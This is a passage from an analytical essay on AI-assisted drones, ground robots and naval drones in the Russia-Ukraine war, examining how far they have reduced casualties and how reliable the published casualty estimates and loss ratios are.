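The software's popularity does not prove the higher figures, because an army would want it even if the true improvement were a small fraction of what CSIS reports. The TFL-1 module costs about $70, and UNITED24 Media prices a complete drone that carries it at $448. The module thus adds a little under a fifth to the cost of the drone, and it pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 15 to about 18 percent.

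### From trials to supply roads

Self-guiding drones were too rare in 2024 to affect casualties in the Ukraine war much. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built. Even if those drones hit 75 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent, the average hit rate would have risen only to 15.3 percent. It would be 21 percent if a tenth of all drones had the software, and 45 percent if half did.

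In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that tracks the fighting daily, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". The drones followed moving targets badly, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, half the average distance that CSIS had reported three months earlier. Video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Euromaidan Press reported in the war's fourth year that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets.

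By the summer of 2026, AI-guided drones were in wide use. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), a reply to Jajcay, the war journalist Axe writes that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time. But Axe reports that short-range FPV drones received AI guidance on a large scale from 2025 and that fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026. Since that spring, the middle-strike drones have been attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) from the contested strip at the front. One of them is the Hornet, made by Swift Beat. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that this company, founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, now calls itself Perennial Autonomy.

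Guidance should matter more on these aircraft because, at long range, hills and the curve of the earth block the radio signal even when nobody is jamming it. The manufacturer who complained to ISW about small quadcopters also said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly farther. Axe thinks the new drones may prove decisive, but he gives no hit rate for them. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones, but much more to their integration with infantry and artillery.

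Ukraine also uses terminal guidance against other drones. Earlier in the war it used machine guns, missiles and jamming against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. In August 2025 it began to deploy interceptor drones under human control. In a New York Times report that Low (2026) reposted in June, Maria Varenikova counted dozens of AI-assisted interceptions since November, a modest number for about seven months. These interceptions don't directly add to enemy casualties, since Shaheds carry no crew, but they may save the people the drones would have hit.

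No public figure shows what share of Ukraine's drones now carries terminal guidance. *Smart weapons*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones. Officials want every front-line drone to have such capabilities. When the $448 drone came out, Azhnyuk predicted that most drones at the front would have similar guidance within six to nine months. NPR's report of October 2026 mentions only "dozens" of units using his company's model. The share is probably well above the 0.5 percent of 2024, but any more precise figure would be a guess.

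### Cables, decoys and paint

Such a drone can be jammed only before it locks onto its target, though the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes jamming it as impossible. According to CSIS, the portable jammers with which Russia protects valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on at 500 metres can get through. But Russia also jams much larger areas. According to ISW, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russian jammers were along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep in contact with drones after launch. A drone that loses contact with its pilot there has no target to lock onto. Some drones can hold their speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot regains control, but this helps only if the jamming ends before the target.

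Fibre-optic control overcomes jamming without AI. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so jammers can't block them. The pilot keeps control until impact and can break off at the last moment if the target turns out to be a decoy or a civilian. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours until a vehicle passes.

The cable has drawbacks. Jajcay, who did not fly these drones himself, reports that it can snag on obstacles and that the drone cannot safely circle or double back. Several pilots he spoke to resisted using these drones. In mid-2025, a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range. A cable also does not make up for a pilot's lack of skill, and it cannot extend to the supply roads far behind the front that a Hornet can reach.

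Both armies turned to fibre-optic cables while machine vision was still unreliable. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The proportion elsewhere may be much lower. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, put it at 32 percent for Ukraine as a whole in April. Axe argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem, but the National Guard's choice suggests that many units trust a cable more, at least at short range. If Ukrainian drones hit more often in 2026 than in 2024, cables account for part of the improvement.

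Other countermeasures work against the camera and the software. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. CSIS's interviewees say that AI can pick out decoys that deceive the human eye if engineers keep retraining it on new footage. But in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer of Ukraine's drone forces says that AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could see in battlefield tests. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases, Russian crews put different paint and tyres on their aircraft to make them look less like the images stored in a drone. The obvious remedies, a sharper camera or a more powerful onboard computer, make a disposable weapon more expensive.

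Some defences are meant to stop a drone however accurately it is guided. Russian vehicles, for example, now drive into attacks under anti-drone netting.

### The fog of 13 November

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, publish a daily count of the Russian soldiers they say they have killed or wounded. *Ukraine’s drone forces report record 806 Russian troops hit in one day* (NV, 2026) describes a record from early November, when 295 of the 806 soldiers reported hit were counted as killed. On 12 November the count was 688. It fell to 437 the next day, when Russian troops attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, according to *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026).

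That is a drop of 36 percent in a day. Some of it may be ordinary variation, since the count had already fallen by more than 100 from the record. But an attack brings soldiers out of their shelters, so in clear weather the count might well have risen. The figures come from the force itself. They cover all its drones, with and without AI, so they cannot show how guided drones did compared with manual ones.

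Still, better guidance does not solve the problems fog causes. Fog keeps some drones on the ground and hides targets from reconnaissance drones, so crews don't know where to send the rest. Even if an attack drone gets close, its software cannot lock onto a vehicle that does not appear in the picture. Thermal cameras help at night, but they also work less well in fog. Radar and sound sensors are alternatives, but they have limits too.

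Fog matters more as an army relies more on drones. Thomas reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, credits drones with over 95 percent of battlefield strikes. In *The winter fog has arrived. Expect Russian tanks* (2026), Axe writes that Russian commanders send armoured vehicles forward when fog keeps the defenders from seeing them. Two weeks later, in *Russian troops love fog* (2026), he noted that there had been much less fog than usual and that a clear winter could go very badly for Russia. The number of casualties in a season may therefore depend on the weather as well as on the software.

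### Who chooses the target

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target, and The Fourth Law told NPR the same about its drones. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, who agreed that nobody had yet fielded a reliable weapon that navigates, finds, selects and strikes on its own. Each of these functions exists separately and is becoming common.

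The one prominent claim to the contrary on the Ukrainian side comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts his claim that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding to attack. Kyiv has not confirmed it. One developer's word about a two-year-old test is weak evidence, and the claim would be hard to check because a drone that cuts its link may leave no video or operator's log. Russia's V2U drone also reportedly selects its own targets.

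Target recognition can weaken human control over the decision to attack. Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that puts a square around a target a kilometre away, which the pilot may not have seen. The pilot still decides whether to attack, but is now approving a suggestion, and has little basis for rejecting it if they cannot make out the target.

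Terminal guidance still leaves drone crews in danger. A pilot must fly each drone to within sight of its target, so operators cannot work from farther away, as they might with full autonomy. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia has made a priority of killing drone operators, through a specialised organisation called Rubicon.

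## Robots in the jobs where soldiers are killed

In Ukraine, supply trips such as carrying water to a trench are among the most dangerous things soldiers do, and aiming software does little to make them safer. Drones have turned the ground on both sides of the front line into a kill zone, where any movement is dangerous. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* describes how this zone widened in about a year from a few kilometres to as much as 15 or 20. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, put it at 25 kilometres on each side in May 2026, according to LB.ua (2026).

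The Lowy Institute considers getting into and out of front-line positions the most dangerous task, and the cause of many Ukrainian casualties. Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* why supply trips are so exposed. Trucks stop well behind the front, and crews move the load to pick-ups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles. Soldiers carry it the last stretch on foot. Each transfer shrinks the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

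### Supplies and the wounded

Ground robots, mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles, have taken over a larger share of supply work than of any other dangerous job. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that they handle 80 percent of logistics in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 percent in the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. One robot can carry up to 450 pounds (about 200 kg). According to Bidochko, the brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025, and a year later they were delivering 300 tons a month.

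These figures come from places where robots are unusually common. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives roughly 80 percent for front-line logistics as a whole, but that may be the 3rd Assault Brigade's figure applied to the entire army. Heavy aerial drones also do some of this work, and they bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

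Evacuating wounded soldiers by robot is harder than carrying supplies because the soldier can die on the way. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot to fetch a wounded soldier about 12 km away. An FPV drone hit the robot, and the robot's operators briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived. The round trip took more than 12 hours, an average of at most 2 km/h, which could be too slow for someone who is bleeding badly.

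The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In another case Bidochko describes, a soldier spent 33 days stranded near Russian positions. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64 km mission. Few commanders would have sent a second team of soldiers after losing the first, so without robots he might never have been rescued. For the same reason, the seven robots shouldn't be counted as seven rescue teams saved.

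### What the mission count measures

Ukraine's ground robots completed 2,931 missions in November 2025, according to *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports Defence Ministry data showing 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October. In November 2026 the robots completed 31,769, nearly eleven times as many as a year earlier, according to *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (h.ua, 2026), a digest of Ukrainian news reports. Growth had slowed by then, with only about 5 percent more missions a day than in October.

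The increase early in the year came from robots spreading to more units. Bidochko reports that 117 units used them in January and 230 in May. Missions per unit fell slightly, from about 64 to 61.

Most missions are supply runs. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. Evacuations appear to be a small part of the total. h.ua reports that the National Guard's robots moved almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuated 499 soldiers. If each delivery weighed 200 kg, they evacuated one person for about every 60 deliveries.

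Units log each successful mission in Delta, the software Ukraine's forces use to follow the battle, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify it. The unit then earns points to spend on equipment. This gives units a reason to record every trip, and perhaps to split one load across two trips, so better record-keeping may explain some of the growth in recorded missions. Because the system rewards only successes, the mission count doesn't show how many robots fail to arrive.

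No official loss rate per mission is public. *Future Warfare*, an article in the trade publication Robot Today, estimates that a logistics robot survives seven or eight trips before the enemy hits it or it breaks down. At that rate, October's missions would have used up about 4,200 robots, and the more than 200,000 missions since January about 27,000. These totals are at least plausible, since the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) reports contracts for more than 22,000 robots by late August. One brigade told a manufacturer in late 2025 that it was losing two to five robots a day.

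### How many soldiers the robots spare

Nobody has published a count of the soldiers whose lives robots have saved. In an April 2026 speech, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (President of Ukraine, 2026), Volodymyr Zelenskyy equated 22,000 robot missions with lives saved "more than 22,000 times". That would be true only if every mission had replaced a trip on which somebody would have died. The Defence Ministry is more careful and refers to lives "potentially saved".

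The most widely quoted estimate is that robots reduce casualties by 30 percent. The Modern War Institute, citing Ukraine's General Staff, says robots have already achieved this. Bidochko says the General Staff used a model in 2024 to estimate that systematic use of robots could reduce losses by up to 30 percent in the units they supported. Bidochko's version is more convincing because Ukrainian industry delivered only 2,000 ground robots in 2024, too few for anyone to have measured such an effect across the army.

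As a rough illustration, if half of October's missions each replaced a trip by two soldiers, and each soldier had a 1 percent chance of becoming a casualty per trip, the robots would have prevented about 310 casualties that month. If the chance was 5 percent, they would have prevented about 1,570. A real estimate depends almost entirely on the risk per trip and the share of missions that people would otherwise have carried out, and Ukraine publishes neither number.

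*Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that losing these robots is forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If true, this suggests that the robots had been replacing people on those runs. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, though, because the General Staff's separate tally for the whole period since 2022 is only 3,213.

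However many soldiers the robots save, most are saved by remote control rather than AI. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that people still drive most ground robots over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, while software does narrow jobs such as highlighting enemy positions. The head of the company Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Satellite internet has probably mattered more than AI so far, because early robots could be controlled from only two to five kilometres away and supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres.

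Ukrainian robots could need AI more as Russia improves its jamming. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded equipment that floods the frequencies of Starlink, the satellite network many of these robots depend on. A robot that loses its link may stop in a crater or on an open road, so developers are working on software that would let it carry on or return by itself. RAND notes that, for now, remotely operated robots do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although the operator survives if the robot is destroyed.

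### Mines and machine guns

Robots also lay and clear mines. The Zmiy, a Ukrainian demining robot that costs about $20,000, can clear 7,000 square metres a day. The National Guard's robots have placed 143,000 mine barriers and other obstacles. There is no comparable figure for how much of this work soldiers still do by hand.

A slow robot can keep several people exposed for longer in order to protect one. Jorge Rivero, the retired US Marine who wrote the Modern War Institute's article, describes spending nearly forty minutes steering a robot towards a suspected bomb in Afghanistan in 2013. He switched between four cameras that gave him no clear view of the ground while the rest of his team waited in the open. On missions where the link to the robot failed, the team leader had to walk up and disarm the bomb himself.

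Robots have barely begun to hold positions. In the best-known case, Ukraine used a Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, to defend an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, drones overhead spotted Russian movements and sent the information to a remote operator. The post would otherwise have needed infantry, but the robot's battery and ammunition limited what it could do. An intersection is also easier to cover with one gun than a wood or a block of ruined houses.

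### Positions taken without infantry

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with FPV drones and dozens of ground robots, some of them carrying machine guns. Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine’s Kharkiv offensive* reports that the robots also laid and cleared mines. People steered the robots by hand throughout, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which cites CSIS.

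A fuller account exists of an attack by the 3rd Assault Brigade in Kharkiv region, which the brigade announced on 9 July 2025. Its infantry had already tried and failed to storm the position, a dugout in a line of trees. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* describes what happened next, relying on the brigade's video and its operators:

1. An FPV drone struck the dugout, and an operator drove a ground robot with three anti-tank mines to the entrance and detonated it.
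2. The dugout was still partly standing, so the crew received an order to hit it again and sent a second robot.
3. Two surviving Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender".
4. A Ukrainian pilot flew a small reconnaissance drone down to them and led them to Ukrainian lines.
5. Infantry moved in, took the whole line of trees in 15 minutes without firing, and secured it.

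People gave the orders, steered every machine and occupied the ground afterwards. The robots spared the infantry the assault, which is usually the worst part, but Russian drones could still reach the soldiers who then held the trees.

In the April 2026 speech, Zelenskyy said that uncrewed systems alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war". He named no place or date, and in *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, 404 Media could not tell which operation he meant. His description fits the attack of July 2025. If he meant a later operation, it was probably not the first of its kind.

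Such attacks have since become more common. A member of NC13, the company that carried out the July attack, told AFP in April that the company had completed more than 100 robot operations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine unit says it has launched over 100 robot attacks*. Most of the targets he listed were shelters, command posts and enemy soldiers, which can be destroyed without taking ground. Russia says it has also attacked with robots. Trench Art, a newsletter, describes a purported Russian assault in which one robot exploded at a Ukrainian position, a second fired grenades into it and a third laid mines to guard against a counterattack.

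Armed robots also fail. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated a much larger robot attack in November. He expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. An infantry assault that failed the same way could have killed dozens of people, but Ukraine might never have ordered one. RAND's commentary is more sceptical about using robots as infantry, because they cannot climb, jump or wade as soldiers can. It predicts that they will be most useful in support roles for the foreseeable future.

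### The Black Sea

Ukraine has used uncrewed boats to attack a Russian fleet it could not have fought ship against ship. The Atlantic Council credits these boats with sinking several warships, breaking Russia's blockade and forcing most of the remaining fleet out of occupied Crimea. Ukrainian missiles also threatened the fleet, and had sunk its flagship, the *Moskva*, in 2022.

Russia moved ships from Sevastopol, their main base in Crimea, to escape Ukraine's uncrewed boats. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) reports that Russia did not anticipate how far the boats would eventually reach. Ukraine later struck ships at Novorossiysk, a Russian port hundreds of nautical miles away. It has also fitted boats with missiles, which shot down a Russian helicopter and fighter aircraft in 2025, and with aerial drones that can attack coastal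 radars.

Ukraine's boats had no crews aboard, so Ukraine lost no sailors when one was sunk. But it had no fleet that could have made these attacks with crews, so it is hard to say that the boats saved sailors it would otherwise have lost. They mainly let Ukraine inflict losses at almost no risk to its own people. This too was done mostly by remote control. CSIS judged in 2025 that efforts to extend autonomy to vessels were still early and experimental. Dependence on a remote link can also endanger others. Electronic warfare sent one Ukrainian boat off course, and it exploded in a Romanian port.

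A clearer case of machines replacing people comes from the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast. Ukrainian commandos crossed the water to raid it in August 2024. In July 2026, Bidochko reports, an uncrewed boat instead delivered a ground robot, which fired a machine gun with AI-assisted targeting. The AI helped with aim, but Ukrainians stayed out of danger because no landing party was sent.

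### Hunting the crews

Remote control lets operators work farther from the fighting, but they may still be within the enemy's reach. According to Robot Today, drivers of ground robots work up to 10 km from their machines, so they can still be well inside a kill zone 25 km deep. Pilots of short-range drones also work in that zone. They are valuable targets because an army can replace a lost drone far more easily than its pilot, as an operator points out in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025).

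Russia's defence minister created Rubicon, a military drone centre, in August 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reports that it develops drones, trains crews and sends its own detachments to the most important parts of the front, where they typically attack drone teams and supply vehicles. Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and lowered its recruitment standards to do so. Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka blamed it for some Russian advances. They could not hold their positions once they could no longer resupply their infantry and drone crews.

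Other Russian units have adopted the same priority. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Russian forces now try to strike drone teams before assaulting their positions, and that they reportedly captured and killed operators in Druzhkivka. Civilians have suffered as well. An air-defence officer interviewed in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (Kulish, 2026) links a surge of FPV drone attacks on Kharkiv to Rubicon's arrival nearby and suspects that its crews were training by attacking the city's residents.

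Ukraine also targets Russian drone operators. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* says Ukraine was targeting Rubicon's crews by August 2025 and judges that the campaign greatly weakened them. In November 2026, Ukraine's military said it had destroyed a base for Rubicon operators in Berdiansk, 107 km behind the front, according to the magazine Focus. Moving crews farther back may therefore protect them less as strike drones gain range.

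It is unclear how dangerous the work is. Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026) repeats a report that one Ukrainian brigade lost 70 percent of its drone operators to Rubicon in a week. That figure has no named source and describes an exceptional week. According to DroneXL, Brovdi puts his whole force's cumulative casualty rate at 1 percent and claims that 400 Russians die for each Ukrainian it loses, but he is a commander describing his own force.

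Even if Brovdi's ratio is right, it covers only about 2 percent of Ukraine's army. His crews can work from behind the front because infantry hold positions ahead of them, and the ratio leaves out those soldiers' deaths.

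## The casualty record in Ukraine

Brovdi's ratio covers only one branch of Ukraine's forces. The best-known estimate for both armies as a whole is in *Russian Blood and Treasure* (July 2026), a study by the Washington institute CSIS. It estimates that for much of the war Russia suffered two to three casualties for each Ukrainian casualty, and that the ratio rose to nearly 8 to 1 in the first half of 2026. CSIS attributes the rise largely to Ukraine's drones, some of them AI-enabled, and to their attacks on supplies and reinforcements behind the front.

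### How CSIS's totals produce 8 to 1

CSIS does not show its calculation, but it can be reconstructed from two reports CSIS published in 2026. *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, published in January, put casualties up to December 2025 at nearly 1.2 million for Russia and 500,000 to 600,000 for Ukraine. The July study put them at about 1.4 million and 525,000 to 625,000 up to June 2026. Russia's total grew by about 200,000 and both ends of Ukraine's range by 25,000, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

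The ratio therefore depends on a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. The range for Ukraine's casualties is 100,000 wide, four times the increase. The table keeps Russia's casualties at 200,000 and varies Ukraine's.

| Ukrainian casualties, January to June 2026 | Loss ratio |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 25,000 (the rise in CSIS's range) | 8 to 1 |
| 35,000 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 50,000 | 4 to 1 |
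| 71,000 (Ukraine's average rate up to December 2025) | 2.8 to 1 |

Rounding alone could explain much of this spread. If CSIS rounds Ukraine's totals to the nearest 25,000, a published increase of 25,000 could reflect an actual increase of anywhere from almost zero to almost 50,000.

The jump implies a fall in Ukrainian casualties rather than a rise in Russian ones. CSIS estimates that Russia took nearly 35,000 casualties a month in 2025 and between 30,000 and 34,000 a month in 2026. For the ratio to reach 8 to 1, Ukraine's casualties must have fallen from an average of about 12,000 a month to about 4,000. Drones could have contributed to such a fall by destroying shells, vehicles and reinforcements before they reached the front. Because monthly Russian casualties fell slightly, the usual account, in which better-aimed drones hit more Russians, does not explain the jump.

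CSIS's estimates of deaths don't fit well with such a steep fall. Between the two reports, the midpoint of its range for Ukrainian deaths rose by 17,500, from 120,000 to 137,500. If Ukraine took only 25,000 casualties in those six months, 70 percent of them were deaths, compared with about 22 percent up to December. If the share had stayed at 22 percent, 17,500 deaths would imply about 80,000 casualties and a loss ratio of 2.5 to 1. At the lower ends of the ranges, Ukrainian deaths rose by 25,000, which would mean that every new casualty was a death.

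Subtracting the totals in an earlier pair of reports gives an equally odd result. In June 2025, CSIS (2025) estimated over 950,000 Russian casualties and 400,000 Ukrainian ones. Its January report put the totals through December about 250,000 and 150,000 higher, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. If these figures are taken literally, the loss ratio more than quadrupled in the next half-year. This is partly because the June totals covered the killed and wounded, while the January totals also included the missing. CSIS probably also revised its estimates of earlier losses as information came in. It may have separate evidence for the first half of 2026, but its published totals are too rough to establish a ratio for six months.

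The estimates come largely from officials. Jones, who co-wrote the CSIS studies, said in Alpaut's interview *Seth G. Jones* that they drew on discussions with governments and intelligence services from over a dozen countries, along with other data, and used the same method for both sides. These governments presumably have intelligence that researchers lack. But most of the governments Jones named support Ukraine, and some may be repeating what Kyiv told them, so far fewer than a dozen of the sources could be independent.

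The Delphi method has a similar problem. Lawfare published an estimate of Russian deaths that used a modified form of this method as its first step. In a Delphi exercise, experts usually give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The revised estimates can agree more closely without being more accurate.

The independent Russian news outlet Meduza criticised the January figures in *Russia’s military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) because CSIS did not explain how it estimated the wounded, who appear on no public list. For Ukrainian losses, CSIS cited work by Mediazona and the BBC, which count only Russians. Meduza adds that many wounded soldiers return to service, so a soldier wounded twice can count as two casualties even if he returns both times.

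### Counts of the dead

Deaths leave more records than wounds, so they offer a partial check. Mediazona, another independent Russian outlet, works with the BBC's Russian service to list Russia's dead by name, using relatives' posts, local news and officials' statements. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) reports 248,800 confirmed deaths as of 11 September. By early November the count had reached 285,023, according to Zoria's *The BBC has named 285,023 dead Russian soldiers* (2026). Because many deaths never become public, Mediazona and Meduza also estimate the full death toll from excess deaths among men in Russia's register of inheritance cases.

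In November 2026 hackers gave journalists data from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September. Mediazona considers the data genuine, partly because they are consistent with its own list of names. Including the missing, it puts the toll at around 700,000.

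The registered deaths fit CSIS's estimate of 400,000 to 450,000 by the end of June if about 20,000 soldiers died each month after that. The higher figure is about 150,000 more than even the top of CSIS's range would imply for late November, so CSIS may have underestimated Russia's deaths over the whole war, and therefore the loss ratio.

The gap between counts is proportionally wider for Ukraine. In February 2026 President Zelenskyy put the number of dead at 55,000. By January, UALosses, a database run by anonymous volunteers, had already named 87,000 dead and 85,900 missing. That same month CSIS estimated 100,000 to 140,000 deaths. Meduza calculates that this range is plausible only if about half of the missing are alive and the UALosses list of the dead is complete. In Russia, such lists include only 50 to 60 percent of the dead.

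Meduza's preliminary figure for Russian deaths by the end of 2025 was about 300,000. Compared with the names UALosses has listed, that is 3.4 Russian deaths for each Ukrainian one if all of Ukraine's missing survived, and 1.7 if all of them died. Meduza also found almost equal numbers of dead officers, 6,534 Ukrainian and 6,168 Russian. Total Russian deaths could still be much higher than Ukrainian deaths if Russian officers stay back while enlisted men attack, but CSIS did not discuss the similar officer counts.

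Estimates of total casualties vary even more. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, June 10, 2026* (2026) collects dozens of them, including one from an unnamed former Western official and one from Dutch military intelligence.

| Estimate for the whole war | Russian casualties | Ukrainian casualties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Western official, February 2026 (killed and wounded) | 1 million | 250,000–300,000 | 3.3–4 to 1 |
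| Dutch military intelligence, April 2026 ("permanent losses") | 1.2 million | 500,000 | 2.4 to 1 |
| CSIS, to December 2025 | nearly 1.2 million | 500,000–600,000 | 2–2.4 to 1 |
| CSIS, to June 2026 | 1.4 million | 525,000–625,000 | 2.2–2.7 to 1 |

The former official's figure for Ukraine is at least 250,000 below the middle of CSIS's range for two months earlier. That gap is ten times the increase on which the 8-to-1 ratio is based. In all four estimates, Russia has taken at least twice as many casualties as Ukraine, but none of the other three includes a separate ratio for early 2026. UALosses could provide a check once late reports have come in and someone has sorted the names by date of death.

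### How many casualties drones cause

Drones cause 75 to 85 percent of Russian casualties by some estimates, and over 90 percent by estimates that CSIS cites. Ukraine's own count, reported in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), is 302,000 casualties from its drones between 1 January and 25 October, with a peak of nearly 34,000 in March.

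The share of Russian casualties attributed to drones depends on the casualty total used. Ukraine's count of drone casualties for January to June adds up to 181,346, or about 91 percent of the 200,000 Russian casualties that CSIS's reports imply for those months. That would leave only about 100 casualties a day for artillery, mines, bombs and rifles combined, along a front of more than 1,000 km. CSIS consults Ukrainian officials, so the close match between the two figures is not independent confirmation.

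Ukraine's General Staff reports much higher Russian casualties than CSIS does, so drones account for a smaller share of its total. That total passed 1.5 million on 9 September and reached 1,656,343 on 30 November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026), an increase of about 1,900 a day. In September and most of October the drone count averaged about 1,100 a day, or 58 percent of the General Staff's rate. The periods do not match exactly, and losses in early November were unusually heavy, but the two official Ukrainian counts should be closer if drones cause over 90 percent of casualties.

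Drones cause so many of the deaths because of the kill zone, the area around the front within reach of drones, which CSIS now describes as roughly 20 to 40 km wide. In January, CSIS reported that vehicles struggled to move within 15 km of the front, so infantry walked the last 10 to 15 km. At 4 km/h, a soldier who walks 15 km is within reach of drones for almost four hours before reaching his trench.

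Russia has adapted by sending soldiers into the kill zone in groups of up to about six, who try to slip between Ukrainian positions. Groups this small are poor targets for artillery and avoid the heavy losses of a massed column. But a drone can pursue a single man, and Russia repeats these attacks constantly, so the casualties accumulate. Attackers have to cross open ground more often than defenders do, though CSIS goes too far when it says Ukrainian forces typically do not send infantry into the kill zone on foot. Ukrainian soldiers have walked up to 25 km to reach their positions.

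### Points for recorded hits

Ukraine awards drone crews points for hits once Brave1 has verified their video of the strike. It also awards points for robot missions. In November 2025 The Guardian reported that Ukraine had raised the reward for killing an infantryman from six points to twelve.

The video requirement makes this count better evidence than an unsupported estimate, because a crew cannot easily invent a strike. But a crew can still gain by reporting a doubtful strike as a success, for instance when a man falls beside an explosion and then crawls out of view. Two crews may also film an attack on the same soldier, or one crew may wound him and another kill him an hour later. Unless the verifiers match the videos, they will count him twice.

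Other errors lower the count. A drone that loses its radio link before impact sends back no final picture, so its hit goes unrecorded unless a second drone is filming. Terminal guidance makes such hits more common, so the system may undercount hits by drones that have it, the weapons whose effect is in question. Mines and artillery often strike when nobody is filming, which could make drones' share of all casualties look too large.

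Points also influence what crews attack. If the points for killing an infantryman double, some crews will switch from attacking trucks to attacking soldiers, and recorded casualties will rise even if the drones have not improved. Comparing casualties before and after such a change would therefore overstate technical progress.

According to Militarnyi, the Unmanned Systems Forces reported hitting 13,468 Russian soldiers in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, an increase of almost half in two months. The rise is difficult to interpret. Better drones, more crews or more complete recording might explain it, but Russia also attacked harder. Rushton (2026) reports in the Kyiv Independent article *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* that Russia had its highest monthly losses of the war in October and a daily record of 2,980 on 8 November. Rushton connects the surge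 to a Russian habit of stepping up operations before peace talks.

### Why more of the casualties die

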